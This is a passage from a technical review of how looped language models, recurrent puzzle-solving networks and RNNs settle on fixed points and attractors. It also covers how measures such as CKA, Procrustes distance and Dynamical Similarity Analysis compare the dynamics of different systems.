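A looped model keeps a state for each token, and these states can settle at different times. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, counted a token in Huginn as converged once its state changed by less than 2% per loop and stayed below that level. Tokens converged after different numbers of loops, and some converged before the tokens preceding them. The correlation between a token's position and its convergence time was only 0.14. An average over the whole text would therefore hide tokens that were still changing. Tokens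 counted as converged could also still drift slowly, by less than 2% per loop.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the path to the fixed point (the transient) matters to later tokens by giving them only its endpoint. When a transformer processes a token, it reads *keys and values*, which are vectors it computed from earlier tokens. In a looped model, each loop normally reads the keys and values that earlier tokens produced in the same loop. The researchers instead kept only those from each token's last loop and supplied them to every loop of later tokens. If later tokens need information from the transient, performance should fall.

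The result depended on the training method. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with a fixed number of loops, and with gradients through all of them, fell from 50.6% to 21.2% on the maths benchmark GSM8K. Models trained with the number of loops sampled from a distribution that the training adjusted stayed within 0.4 points of their original average across several benchmarks.

A small drop is good evidence that later tokens don't need the transients of earlier ones. It doesn't show that a token's own transient is unnecessary, because each new token still runs through all its loops. A large drop is harder to interpret. The model may have used information from the earlier loops, or the early loops may have failed because they received last-loop keys and values, a combination that never occurred in training. Grant and colleagues described this problem of unnatural states.

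Huang and colleagues also trained a smaller network to predict the endpoint for a whole prompt at once. The model ran one loop from the predicted state and then continued as usual. Its average score was 1.0 to 4.5 points lower than the original model's. So for prompt tokens, most of the useful content is in the endpoint, regardless of the path to it.

### Removing an oscillation near the solution

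In these language models, settling and the answer have mostly been measured separately. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, connect the two by intervening on the part of the state that settles last. They studied the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), two small looped networks that solve puzzles such as Sudoku. FPRM stops when its state has almost stopped changing.

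They first used a numerical solver to find a fixed point z* that decodes to the correct solution, and computed the Jacobian J there. They kept the cases where the slowest mode of J oscillated. In FPRM, this mode typically flipped from one side of the solution to the other at each step. In HRM, it spiralled inwards, turning by about 4° per step.

They then split the displacement from z* into u, the coordinate of the oscillating mode, and e, everything else. Near the solution, the two follow

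u_{t+1} = Su_t, e_{t+1} = Ae_t + Bu_t

where S describes the oscillation, A describes how the rest would evolve alone, and B describes how strongly the oscillation drives the rest. Nothing flows back from e to u. This is the same one-way coupling as in the two-unit example at the start of the section, except that u now fades more slowly than e would.

An oscillation that decays slowly can delay the settling of everything it drives. With S = −0.9, A = 0.5 and B = 1, and with u and e both starting at 1, e takes 63 steps to settle within 0.001 of zero. If u starts at 0 instead, e takes 10 steps. Starting u at 0.5 saves only 7 steps, because it halves the size of the oscillation but doesn't change how fast it decays.

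For the intervention, Park and Rusch let a network run until it was close enough to z* for the linear approximation to hold. They then changed the state once, to

z* + e₀ + αUu₀

Here e₀ and u₀ are the values at that moment, and U converts the oscillating coordinate back into a full state. Setting α to 1 leaves the state unchanged, 0.5 halves the oscillation, and 0 removes it. The rest of the state, e₀, stays the same. After this single change, the original nonlinear network ran without further intervention.

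Based on the Jacobian J, the rest of the state should differ after k steps from its value in the run with α = 0 by αQJᵏUu₀, where Q removes the oscillating coordinate. Park and Rusch calculated this difference from J and the state at the moment of intervention, without fitting anything to the later run. In both networks, the measured responses closely matched the predictions in size and in how they changed over time. The predicted reductions in settling time also matched the measured ones. In FPRM, removing the oscillation did not change the decoded answer.

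Across the solutions analysed, factoring out the slowest mode reduced the settling time from 218 to 162 layer evaluations in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM. One step takes 2 layer evaluations in FPRM and 24 in HRM, so the reductions are 28 steps in FPRM and 4 in HRM.

The agreement is close partly because the experiment starts from states where the linear approximation holds, and a linear prediction should work there. The experiment shows that the oscillation delays the rest of the state, and that in FPRM the answer no longer depends on the oscillation this close to the solution. It can't show what the oscillation does farther away.

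### The same kind of oscillation earlier in the run

To study that, Park and Rusch used a different intervention on FPRM. They used the state's recent updates to estimate the direction in which it was alternating. From a chosen moment on, they halved the part of every update along that direction. Some interventions began before the decoded answer had become fixed, and others afterwards.

| Intervention | Change in final accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
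|---|---|---|
| Halving the alternation, early | −5.9 | −13.1 to −0.6 |
| Control along a non-oscillating direction, early | −1.1 | −2.8 to 0.0 |
| Halving the alternation, late | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |

The control removed the same amount of energy from the updates, so weaker updates alone are unlikely to explain the whole loss. Early suppression also delayed when the answer became fixed. The alternation therefore seems to help the network reach the answer and to become unnecessary later. The evidence that it helps is modest, because the interval for early suppression comes close to zero and overlaps with the control's.

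Halving the updates also strongly damps alternation. If the state flips from x to −0.9x, the update is −1.9x. Half of that update takes the state to 0.05x, which removes 95% of the displacement in one step. Near a solution, the late intervention therefore almost eliminates the alternation without changing the answer. Early in a run, halving the updates could prevent the state from exploring both sides of a direction, but the experiment doesn't show whether FPRM works that way.

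These results come from repeated halving along an estimated direction, whereas the experiment near the solution changed the state once, along a mode of the Jacobian. Comparing early and late effects within the table is therefore fairer than comparing them across the two experiments.

### Motion that leaves the content unchanged

A network's equations can prevent some of its state's motion from ever affecting the answer. For example, suppose the state is an arrow in a plane. At each step, the network turns the arrow by 0.1 radians and halves the gap between its length and 1, and the readout uses only the length. If the arrow starts with length 3, its length is 2 after one step, 1.5 after two and within 0.002 of 1 after ten. The arrow keeps turning forever, but turning it by any extra amount wouldn't change its later lengths, so it wouldn't change the answer.

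Rotation is a *symmetry* of this network because rotating the arrow and then updating it gives the same result as updating it and then rotating it. Treating all arrows of the same length as one state gives the *quotient* of the state space by this symmetry. In the quotient, the arrow of length 1 is an ordinary fixed point, although it never stops moving in the original space.

Park and Rusch built the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR), a network based on this principle. It treats pairs of numbers in each token's state as arrows and can turn all of a token's arrows by the same angle without changing its prediction. This symmetry makes the coupling B zero for the rotation, so the rotation can't delay the rest of the state. QRR stops when its next state is nearly a rotated copy of the current one.

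On a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, QRR stopped after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM. Among the runs that stopped, 0.1% of QRR's and 8.9% of FPRM's gave a wrong answer, which suggests that a settled state is not always correct. Besides the symmetry, the two networks also differ in that QRR carries momentum from one update to the next. Without momentum, QRR's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 87.8%.

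QRR doesn't show that the alternation in FPRM was harmless, since Park and Rusch do not claim that the two motions correspond. Also, in the oscillatory memory that Park and colleagues propose, the phase is the stored content. Whether a rotation matters depends on what the readout and later steps do with it, which a plot of the rotation can't show.

### Timing the answer and the state

These cases call for measuring both when the answer becomes fixed and when the state settles. The answer becomes fixed at the first step after which the decoded output never changes. The state settles at the first step after which it stays within a chosen distance of its final value, or of its final orbit if there is a known symmetry. Both measurements require running the network well past its usual stopping point.

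The settling time depends on the chosen distance threshold. If the slowest mode shrinks by 10% per step, a threshold ten times stricter adds about 22 steps. A researcher should therefore try several thresholds before concluding that the state settled after the answer appeared.

The next step is to apply the same push at three different times: before the answer becomes fixed, between that moment and settling, and after settling. An early push may change the answer while a late one doesn't, but that pattern alone doesn't show that the fixed point is unused, because a functional point attractor would also absorb a small late push. The late push therefore needs to be large enough to carry the state to a different attractor, if there is one. The answer should then change accordingly if the fixed point holds it until the readout uses it, but should stay the same if the readout has already taken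 it from the transient.

Researchers can also stop the recurrence early. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, tested the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro with different numbers of loops. On GSM8K, it scored 76.9% with two loops, 75.2% with four and 58.2% with eight. On the harder MATH500 problems, the scores were 54.8%, 59.6% and 40.8%. The third and fourth loops were unnecessary for many easier problems but useful for some harder ones. Ouro was trained with four loops, and its state does not reach a fixed point, so it evidently produces its best answers while its state is still changing.

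When accuracy falls after early stopping, the answer may still be present in a form that the output layers can't use, because they never received early states in training. Training a new readout on the early states would check this. For a language model, the test also has to include later tokens, since they use the keys and values of the token that stopped looping early.

Waiting for the state to settle can even reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add four-digit numbers in four loops. In the versions that normalised the whole state after each update, accuracy fell as further loops brought the state to an attractor. They then trained one of these designs with varying numbers of loops and a penalty on slow or growing modes. The state now converged to a stable fixed point, and accuracy stayed at 100% however many loops the network ran.

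## Does the attractor hold outside the training conditions?

Yang and colleagues' addition networks lost accuracy when they ran for more loops than in training. Researchers can also change the input, the starting state, the noise or the difficulty of the task. These changes help test what the attractor does, because different mechanisms can behave identically on the training data. For example, a network that stores a value on an attractor may behave the same as one that has learned a separate response to each familiar case, but differently on unfamiliar cases.

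An attractor that fails under new conditions may still have been used in training. Suppose an experimenter raises both constant drives in the two-unit line attractor from 1 to 1.5. The line moves to x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, and a stored difference of 0.4 doesn't change. If the experimenter raises only the second drive, to 1.2, the difference falls by 0.2 per time unit. A stored difference of 0.4 reaches zero after 2 time units, and every stored difference eventually reaches −1.2. A network trained only with equal drives could still have relied on the line during training.

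Success under new conditions isn't decisive either, since the idle accumulator v would keep adding up evidence from reviews of any kind. A useful test therefore starts from a prediction, which depends on what the researcher changes:

- A new starting state leaves the update rule alone. The state should end at whichever attractor's basin it starts in, even if the network never visited that state in training.
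- A new input changes the update rule, so it can move an attractor or destroy it. The researcher has to find the fixed points again under the new input before predicting what the network will keep.
- Added noise should spread the states around a point attractor only up to a limit, but along a line attractor the spread keeps growing. With random steps of standard deviation 0.1, a unit with λ = 0.5 levels off at a spread of 0.12, while a unit with λ = 1 reaches 1 after 100 steps. Between two basins, stronger noise should cause more switches.
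- An easier version of a puzzle should let the state settle sooner and then stay. This test is the least specific, because it changes the input and often also the distance between the starting state and the solution.

Longer delays mainly test drift, as the section on slow manifolds described.

### Stopping on a track

In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) describe a case where one new input determines whether the attractor holds. They used reinforcement learning to train RNN agents to move along a virtual track, stop in a reward zone and continue to the end. On half the trials nothing marked the zone, so the agent had to work out its own position by adding up its speed over time.

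In the network Hawes and Nolan studied most closely, which had 512 units, the first two principal components traced a curve that matched locations on the track. With the speed input at zero, they found an approximate line of stable fixed points for the stretch before the reward zone, so the network could store the agent's location while the agent stood still. This network's training normally included zero speed. They also trained a variant whose speed was never zero, and when they set its speed input to zero after training, its state left the curve and the network lost the agent's location.

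The variant may have used its location state whenever it was moving, so the failure doesn't count against (e), the claim that later computation uses the state. But it suggests that the line of fixed points comes from training on stops rather than from learning to add up speed.

To test (e) in the standard network, Hawes and Nolan clamped the first two components at values from chosen points on the curve. The agent stopped all along the track when the values came from just before or inside the reward zone, and never stopped when they came from far from it. Because the clamp acted at every step, the result shows that the network uses the state, but not that the network can hold the state without the clamp.

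The standard network also worked when Hawes and Nolan halved or doubled the speeds. They then split its recurrent weights into 512 simple patterns, or modes, and kept only the strongest. Five modes were enough for over 75% of the reward at the training speeds, but at half speed the network needed more than 128 to find an unmarked zone reliably. The weaker modes correct errors in the location state one step after an unexpected speed. Similarly, clamping the third principal component, which mostly carries speed, had an effect only when the speeds differed from those in training. A component can therefore look unused because the training conditions don't require it.

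### Easy puzzles that HRM cannot hold

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) from the last section applies the same block, called a segment, up to 16 times and receives the puzzle again each time. It is trained on transformed copies of 1,000 very hard Sudokus from the Sudoku-Extreme dataset, and it solves 55.0% of the test puzzles.

Its training method assumes that a correct solution is a fixed point. After each segment, the loss compares the decoded answer with the solution, but the gradient runs through that segment alone. At a fixed point z*, the exact derivative with respect to the weights θ is

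∂z*/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

and the method leaves out the inverse. This works only if z* really is a fixed point and J is small there. For a single unit with an eigenvalue of 0.5, the shortened gradient is half the true one, and with an eigenvalue of 0.9 it is a tenth.

In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) tested whether HRM stays at a solution once it has found it. On the hard test puzzles, later segments left the correct answer unchanged. They then made very easy puzzles by blanking one row or one cell of a completed grid. HRM remained stable on only about 75% of these. On one puzzle with a single row missing, it had the right answer for two segments and then replaced it with wrong ones. On another with a single cell missing, it was wrong throughout. The architecture doesn't force HRM to copy the digits it is given, so it can get those wrong too.

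The puzzle is part of HRM's update rule, so each puzzle has its own fixed points. The solution to an easy puzzle can therefore be unstable while the solution to a hard one is stable. Instability on easy puzzles refutes only the general claim that HRM stays at any correct solution. An earlier study confirmed that claim on Sudoku-Extreme but missed the exceptions elsewhere.

Ren and Liu attribute the instability to a lack of nearly finished grids in the training data. For every training puzzle, they added a copy with a random share of the blanks filled in. The retrained network no longer failed on the easy puzzles or drifted away from solutions, and its accuracy on the hard ones rose to 59.9%. The gain is small, as expected if HRM already stayed at its solutions to hard puzzles once it reached them, so most of the remaining failures must have had another cause.

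### Two rival points for one puzzle

HRM's error, averaged over all test puzzles, fell smoothly from segment to segment. On individual puzzles, the error typically stayed level for many segments and then dropped to zero almost at once, or never reached zero. Averaging smooths out these jumps. For example, if 16 puzzles switch from wrong to right one per segment, their average error falls in a straight line.

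Ren and Liu plotted the latent state along its first two principal components and saw four patterns. Some runs reached the solution within the first few segments, and others stayed in one place before jumping to the solution. Some failed runs wandered or oscillated, while others settled at a point that decoded to a wrong answer. Ren and Liu call such a point a *spurious fixed point*.

Ren and Liu took one puzzle that HRM solved only after lingering and started the network from many different states in the plotted plane. From states nearer the correct point, HRM reached the solution in one or two segments. From states nearer the wrong point, it first went to that point and stayed for a long and variable number of segments, or permanently. A clear boundary separated the two regions. They report the same behaviour throughout this group of puzzles.

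This is good evidence that both points attract nearby states within the plane, but weaker evidence that the wrong point is a true attractor. HRM is deterministic and the puzzle stays the same, so a state inside an attractor's basin can never leave. In runs that lingered and then escaped, the wrong point was therefore probably a saddle or a ghost, perhaps with an exit that the two-dimensional plot doesn't show.

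A saddle could also explain why the delays vary so much. If a displacement along the exit direction grows by 50% per segment, it takes about 11 segments to reach 1 from 0.01, and about 17 from 0.001, one more than HRM normally runs. The same point would then look like a delay in one run and a permanent trap in another. Much longer runs, or the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the wrong point, would help tell these cases apart.

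Ren and Liu also counted the conflicts (repeated digits in a row, column or box) in the decoded grids. The wrong point was a shallow local minimum of this count in the plotted plane. On the straight path from it to the solution, the number of conflicts rose slightly and then fell to zero. HRM might therefore get stuck the way a search for fewer conflicts does, but Ren and Liu warn that it is too early to say HRM carries out such a search.

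Pushing the latent state directly did not reliably let HRM escape. Ren and Liu mention in a footnote that pushes in arbitrary directions typically made it unstable, though a few led to solutions it had not found before. They don't give the sizes of the pushes or a success rate, and random pushes may mostly have produced the unnatural activations described earlier.

### What the 96.9% measures

Ren and Liu then varied the puzzle and the weights instead of the state. They made nine versions of each puzzle by relabelling its digits, for example by swapping the 1s and 7s. They also used ten checkpoints, copies of the network saved during the second half of training. They excluded runs that didn't halt within the limit and took the most common answer among the rest.

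| Runs that vote | Original training | Easier puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten checkpoints | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelled puzzles | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

If every checkpoint is run on every version, the 96.9% result requires 90 to 100 runs per puzzle. It means that for nearly all test puzzles, the right answer is the most common one among runs that halt. This can be true even if most runs fail. If three of ten runs find the solution and the other seven give seven different wrong answers, the solution wins with three votes, since each wrong answer gets only one.

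The comparable figure for a single run is 59.9%, so the result doesn't show that a single run has become reliable. It also doesn't show that a trapped state can escape, because each run starts afresh with a different input or different weights, and so has different fixed points.

Ren and Liu see the benefit of repeated attempts as support for their view that HRM is "guessing" instead of reasoning. But voting would also help a network that improved its answer gradually and sometimes went wrong. The sudden jumps on individual puzzles are better evidence for their view.

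Which of the two kinds of failure is more common depends on the task. On 30 × 30 mazes, HRM failed mostly because it didn't stay at its solutions, and spurious fixed points were rarer. A single run solved 74.5% of the mazes, and a vote among ten checkpoints solved 92.1%.

### A real attractor with the wrong answer

Perturbing a network can show that a state is an attractor, but no stability test can show whether that state encodes the correct answer. To check this, the researcher has to decode the state and compare it with the known solution.

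An attractor can be functional even if it is wrong. Suppose HRM settles at a wrong point and its output layers turn that state into a wrong grid. If moving the state to the correct point changes the output to the correct grid, the network is using its state as the attractor account predicts. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of whether an attractor is functional. A network may fail because its state doesn't settle or because it settles at a wrong point. In HRM, training on nearly finished puzzles addressed the first problem but left much of the second.

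### Training correct solutions to be stable

Researchers have since tried to train networks so that correct solutions are stable and wrong ones are not. Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Reasoning Models*, started from a flow model, which turns random noise into a completed grid in small steps. At each step, the network predicts a probability for every digit in every cell. They fed each prediction s back as an extra input, along with the puzzle c and the partly denoised grid x_t:

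s_{k+1} = D(x_t, c, s_k)

With x_t and c held fixed, this is an update rule for s. The state s is unusually easy to interpret because it is a candidate solution.

Conventional training feeds the network a prediction made in a single pass over a noisy copy of the correct grid. In use, the network receives predictions it has already revised many times, including errors that never appeared in training. Its states therefore fall outside the training conditions even on ordinary puzzles. Networks trained this way solved 32.6% of Sudoku-Extreme. With more steps, their predictions changed less and less but moved further from the correct solution, so the networks were settling on confident wrong answers.

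Helbling and colleagues' remedy, *Fixed-Point Forcing*, takes the prediction from a series of the network's own steps. Mean accuracy over three training runs rose to 99.2%. Wrong states now tended to keep changing while correct ones settled, so the amount by which a prediction was still changing separated correct from incorrect answers almost perfectly. The score for this separation rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 1.00.

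Two details weaken the comparison slightly. Fixed-Point Forcing starts from a network that has already been trained conventionally, and it can double the number of training steps, so some of the gain could come from the extra training. The perfect score, if it comes from the final predictions, is based on only about eight failures, because the network solved 99.2% of the 1,000 test puzzles.

*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) defines the model's output as a fixed point. Its *Attractor Models* use a numerical solver to find a state that the update rule leaves unchanged, then decode that state. A version with 27 million parameters solved 91.4% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and 93.1% of the mazes, while a version with 7 million solved only 54.3% and 46.7%.

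A fixed point found by a solver need not be an attractor. The rule y → 3 − 2y has a fixed point at 1, but repeating the rule from 1.1 gives 0.8, 1.4 and 0.2, each further from 1. A solver that extrapolates from past steps, like the one Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad use, can still land on 1. They say that they generally observed stable fixed points, but acknowledge that their theory assumes this stability and that training doesn't guarantee it.

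They also argue that training keeps the fixed points stable, because the exact gradient contains (I − J)⁻¹, which grows without limit as an eigenvalue of J approaches 1. But a fixed point can also become unstable when an eigenvalue passes −1, as in the example, and the inverse stays small there. The puzzle models also use only an approximation to this gradient.

In their language models, a first network proposes an answer and a solver refines it until it settles at a fixed point. After training, this refinement adds little, since decoding the proposal directly matched or nearly matched the results from the refined answer. The fixed point may still have shaped what the first network learned during training.

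Neither Helbling and colleagues nor Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad report perturbing the state of a trained network and tracking whether it returns. In the closest result, solvers converged in 71.3% of cases when started from zero, 78.9% when started from random noise and 99.7% when started from the proposal. But each figure comes from a separately trained model, so the comparison doesn't map the basins of any one network.

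A researcher could test Flow Reasoning Models directly by overwriting a few cells in s after the network has solved a puzzle, holding the other inputs fixed, and checking whether the next predictions restore the solution. Starting s from a complete but wrong grid would test whether any spurious fixed points remain. The test should also include very easy puzzles, because these exposed the instability in HRM.

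### Data from one basin

Ren and Liu were able to find the wrong points in HRM because they could start the network anywhere. Researchers who fit a model to recordings of an unknown system cannot choose where that system starts. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) examines what researchers can learn from such a model about a basin that the recorded trajectories never entered.

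They prove that for a system with several attractors, a perfect fit in one basin generally doesn't determine the dynamics in another. If the model class is flexible enough, infinitely many models match the recorded basin exactly and are wrong elsewhere. The system ẋ = x − x³, with attractors at −1 and 1, shows why. Keep this rule for negative x, and for positive x use

ẋ = x − cx² − x³

The two rules join smoothly at zero for any c. With c = 1.5, the attractor on the right is at 0.5 instead of 1. Trajectories that start on the left never cross zero, so no amount of data from there can determine c.

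A researcher who knows that the rule has the form ax + bx³ everywhere, however, can normally determine a and b from a single trajectory on the left, and therefore the attractor on the right. Göring and colleagues prove a general version of this for models built from a known list of functions, provided that the list contains the right terms and the trajectory is not one of the special ones that several sets of coefficients fit equally well. Nobody has such a list for brains.

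One test of the flexible case used a simulated oscillator with two stable resting points, each with its own basin of attraction. Three common types of model, each trained 50 times on four trajectories from one basin, generally failed in the other. More data from the first basin didn't help, but training on data from both basins quickly did.

Göring and colleagues took 20 models that already represented both basins and continued training them on only one. The error in that basin hardly changed, while the error in the other rose about twentyfold. Training can thus erase an attractor that the data no longer cover, without noticeably worsening the fit.

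A model of a brain circuit fitted in one basin can't be trusted to predict what happens after a push into another. The experimenter has to make some of those pushes and record where the activity settles. Tolle and colleagues' simulations of a two-well system also suggest this.

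## Do comparisons of dynamics reveal what comparisons of shape miss?

Researchers who can't push a circuit from one basin into another often compare it with a network whose mechanism they know. If activity in a brain area closely resembles activity in a network with a line attractor, they may infer that the brain area has a line attractor too. The strength of this inference depends on what they compare. Most established measures compare the shapes that the recorded states form, while newer ones compare the rules by which one state leads to the next.

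### Scores for shape

Let X be a table of states recorded from one system, with a row for each sample and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's mean. Let Y be the same for a second system, with matching rows. *Representational similarity analysis* measures how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differ within each system, then correlates the two sets of differences. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) does something similar with inner products between rows:

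CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. *Procrustes distance* is the distance that remains between two sets of points after rotating or reflecting one to match the other as closely as possible.

For activity that changes over time, *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats every time step of every trial as a separate row. The measures then compare step 5 in one system with step 5 in the other, but shuffling the rows of both tables in the same way leaves XᵀY and all three scores unchanged. Whether a state returns after a disturbance depends on the order of the states, which a shuffled table no longer contains.

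The two-unit line attractor and the impostor with a fixed input rest at the same states, so comparing their resting activity gives a perfect score, even though only the line attractor would keep a displaced value.

### High scores from random numbers

Cloos and colleagues tested what a high similarity score guarantees by optimising the score directly. For each of five recordings from monkeys, they started with a table of random numbers the same size as the recording and adjusted the numbers by gradient-based optimisation until the similarity score was close to its maximum of 1. During the optimisation, they trained decoders to read the task variables from the table.

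In one of the five experiments, the monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots, depending on a cue. Tables that scored close to 1 on CKA, or on linear regression without regularisation, still contained less decodable information about the cue than the recording did. The threshold for a good score also differed between recordings. An angular Procrustes score above 0.5 could be good for a recording from prefrontal cortex, while a recording from the frontal eye field required more than 0.8.

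CKA can miss task information because it gives large components extra weight. Cloos and colleagues replaced one principal component of a recording, number k, with noise of the same variance. If sᵢ is the variance of component i, the similarity between the altered recording and the original is approximately

CKA ≈ Σ_{i≠k} sᵢ² / Σᵢ sᵢ²

Suppose one component has 90% of the variance and a second has 10%, and only the second carries the task variable. Replacing the second with noise removes the variable completely, but CKA is still 0.81/0.82, or 0.99, while the angular Procrustes score falls to 0.71. For the frontal eye field recording, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse. CKA's insensitivity to small components matters most for oblique networks, in which small components carry the output.

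A different optimiser might have found high-scoring tables with more task information, but a single high-scoring table without it is enough to show that a high score doesn't guarantee task information. The result also matters for attractors, because the optimised tables score almost as well as the recording despite having no update rule that could hold or restore a state.

### From a recording to a matrix

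*Dynamical Similarity Analysis* (DSA), which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond Geometry*, compares how states evolve. It has three steps.

The first is *delay embedding*, which stacks each recorded state with several earlier ones. To see why this helps, suppose a researcher records only x_t = cos(30°·t), one coordinate of a point moving round a circle. A value of 0.5 does not determine the next value, which is 0 if x is falling and 0.87 if x is rising. Two successive values do determine it:

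x_{t+1} = 1.73x_t − x_{t−1}

Enough delays can therefore substitute for unrecorded variables. They can also make nonlinear dynamics approximately linear. This linearization is based on the *Koopman operator*, which describes how functions of the state evolve instead of the state itself. For example, the rule that sends x₁ to 0.9x₁ and x₂ to 0.5x₂ + x₁² is nonlinear, but x₁, x₂ and x₁² evolve linearly together because each step multiplies x₁² by 0.81. Most nonlinear systems need infinitely many such quantities for an exact description, so DSA uses an approximation.

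The second step reduces the stacked states to r coordinates, scales them to equal variance and fits a matrix A by regression, so that v_{t+1} ≈ Av_t. The same procedure gives a matrix B for the other system.

The third step finds the distance between the matrices:

d(A, B) = min over orthogonal C of ‖A − CBC⁻¹‖

An orthogonal matrix C is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. C appears twice because it translates a state into the second system's coordinates, where B updates it, and then translates the result back. DSA minimises over C because units in one network don't naturally correspond to units in the other. The minimum has no general formula, so Ostrow and colleagues search for it by gradient descent. If the search stops early or in a poor local minimum, the resulting distance is too large. They also define an angular version of the distance, which ranges from 0 to π.

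### Two rotations, and the price of a slow leak

Suppose that A turns the state by 30° per step and B turns it by 60°. Both trace the same circle, but A brings the state back to its starting point after 12 steps and B after 6. If C is a rotation, CBC⁻¹ is just B, and the distance is

‖A − B‖ = √(4(1 − cos 30°)) = 0.73

If C includes a reflection, CBC⁻¹ turns the state by 60° in the opposite direction, and the distance is 2. The minimum is therefore 0.73. The same calculation gives a distance of 0 between a 30° clockwise turn and a 30° anticlockwise turn.

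Comparing only the two circles would show no difference. Procrustes analysis that pairs the states by time step would show one, because the two systems get out of step. But over 12 steps their states are uncorrelated, so the result is the same as for two unrelated recordings. DSA measures how much their dynamics differ.

The distance may not track what matters for a task, however. Both rotations could store a value in their phase, like the oscillating memories described earlier, even though the distance between them is 0.73. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) used DSA to compare networks pairwise, and some of those networks also had phase codes. In such a comparison, a difference in speed adds to the distance whether or not it affects what the phase encodes.

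The opposite problem is more serious for attractors. Consider three fitted matrices:

| Matrix | Share of the slow value left after 50 steps | DSA distance from the first |
|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 0.5) | 100% | 0 |
| diag(1, 0.1) | 100% | 0.4 |
| diag(0.9, 0.5) | 0.5% | 0.1 |

The first two are line attractors that differ only in how quickly the state returns to the line. The third loses its stored value, but it is much closer to the first than the second is. For matrices like these, the distance depends only on how far the eigenvalues must move to match. Moving an eigenvalue near 1 by a small amount can destroy a memory, even though a larger move near 0 makes little difference. Researchers comparing memories should therefore inspect the slow eigenvalues as well as the overall distance.

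### Networks with known dynamics

Ostrow and colleagues first tested networks with different shapes but equivalent dynamics. They trained 240 recurrent networks of 50 units, with four architectures and two activation functions, on the 3-bit flip-flop task. Earlier work had found that networks trained on this task share an arrangement of eight stable fixed points. Procrustes distances grouped the networks by architecture, and a classifier could recover the architecture from them with high accuracy. With DSA, most distances were close to zero, and the classifier did little better than chance.

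A measure that always returned zero would pass this test, so it is essential to also test whether DSA separates systems with different dynamics. Ostrow and colleagues used the three decision models built around a saddle, a line attractor and a point attractor, and chose inputs that made their average trajectories indistinguishable. They simulated 100 networks of each type, with 200 noisy trajectories per network. A classifier identified the type almost perfectly from the DSA distances, whereas Procrustes analysis of the average trajectories could not separate the types.

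Part of DSA's advantage came from its data. The Procrustes analysis used only averages, but DSA also used the fluctuations on single trials, which act as small natural pushes. Shape measures can use fluctuations too. According to *Disentangling recurrent neural dynamics with stochastic representational geometry*, measures that combine average trajectories with the noise around them are well suited to comparing noisy dynamics.

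However, comparing the noise at each moment separately is not always enough to distinguish two systems. Take two single units with λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, and scale their noise so that both have a variance of 1. At any one moment, their activity has the same distribution. They differ only in the correlation between successive steps, which is 0.5 for one unit and 0.9 for the other. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) demonstrates this more generally with a distance that accounts for dependence across time. This distance separated recurrent dynamics that average trajectories and moment-by-moment noise correlations could not separate.

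Ostrow and colleagues ran two further tests on a ring attractor. In one, they passed the activity through a function that narrowed the bump and bent the ring into more dimensions. The angular DSA distance from the original stayed between 0.05 and 0.12, while the Procrustes distance did not stay flat. In the other, they removed neurons to cut the ring into a curved line. The DSA distance from the least curved line stayed near zero until the ring was almost complete, then jumped to nearly π/2. A measure that responds to the type of attractor should behave this way.

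In the second test, the network received an input that pushed the bump one way or the other at random, so the bump could cross the closing gap in the ring or stop at the end of the line. If it had stayed in the middle, the recordings would have contained little evidence of the difference between the ring and the line.

### Learning a task from its parts

*Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) tested DSA on networks that combine skills. Earlier work had found that networks trained on a compound task, such as remembering two stimuli and then choosing the weaker one, reuse the dynamics of its simpler subtasks. Networks trained first on more of these subtasks should therefore develop dynamics closer to those of a network trained freely on the whole task.

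The researchers trained 72 networks under each of several schedules and compared each with a freely trained network that had the same settings. They expected untrained networks to differ most, those trained on some of the subtasks to differ less, and those trained on all of them to differ least. DSA recovered this order, but CKA and Procrustes did not. However, DSA did not detect smaller differences, such as that between practising one subtask and practising two.

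On simpler data, the three measures performed much more similarly. Guilhot and colleagues mixed trajectories from the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system, with different noise samples and then reduced the noise. The measured difference, which ideally would stay constant, changed by 0.017 for DSA, 0.039 for Procrustes and 0.045 for CKA. They describe this as at most a very slight advantage for DSA. DSA was also the furthest from zero when both recordings contained the same underlying trajectory. A single DSA value therefore needs a baseline, such as the distance between two noisy recordings of one system.

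Guilhot and colleagues also tested whether networks with more similar dynamics performed more similarly. Across 3,456 comparisons, DSA was the only measure with the expected relationship, but it explained just 12% of the variation in the difference in accuracy between networks (R² = 0.12). The comparisons include the same networks at six stages of training, so they are not independent, and the very small p-value overstates the evidence. Accuracy is also a coarse measure of computation. They note that a similarity measure could respond to activity in a *null space*, the directions that never affect the network's choice.

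### When are two systems the same?

The standard mathematical criterion for equivalent dynamics is *topological conjugacy*. Two update rules f and g are topologically conjugate if some relabelling of states, h, satisfies

h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x

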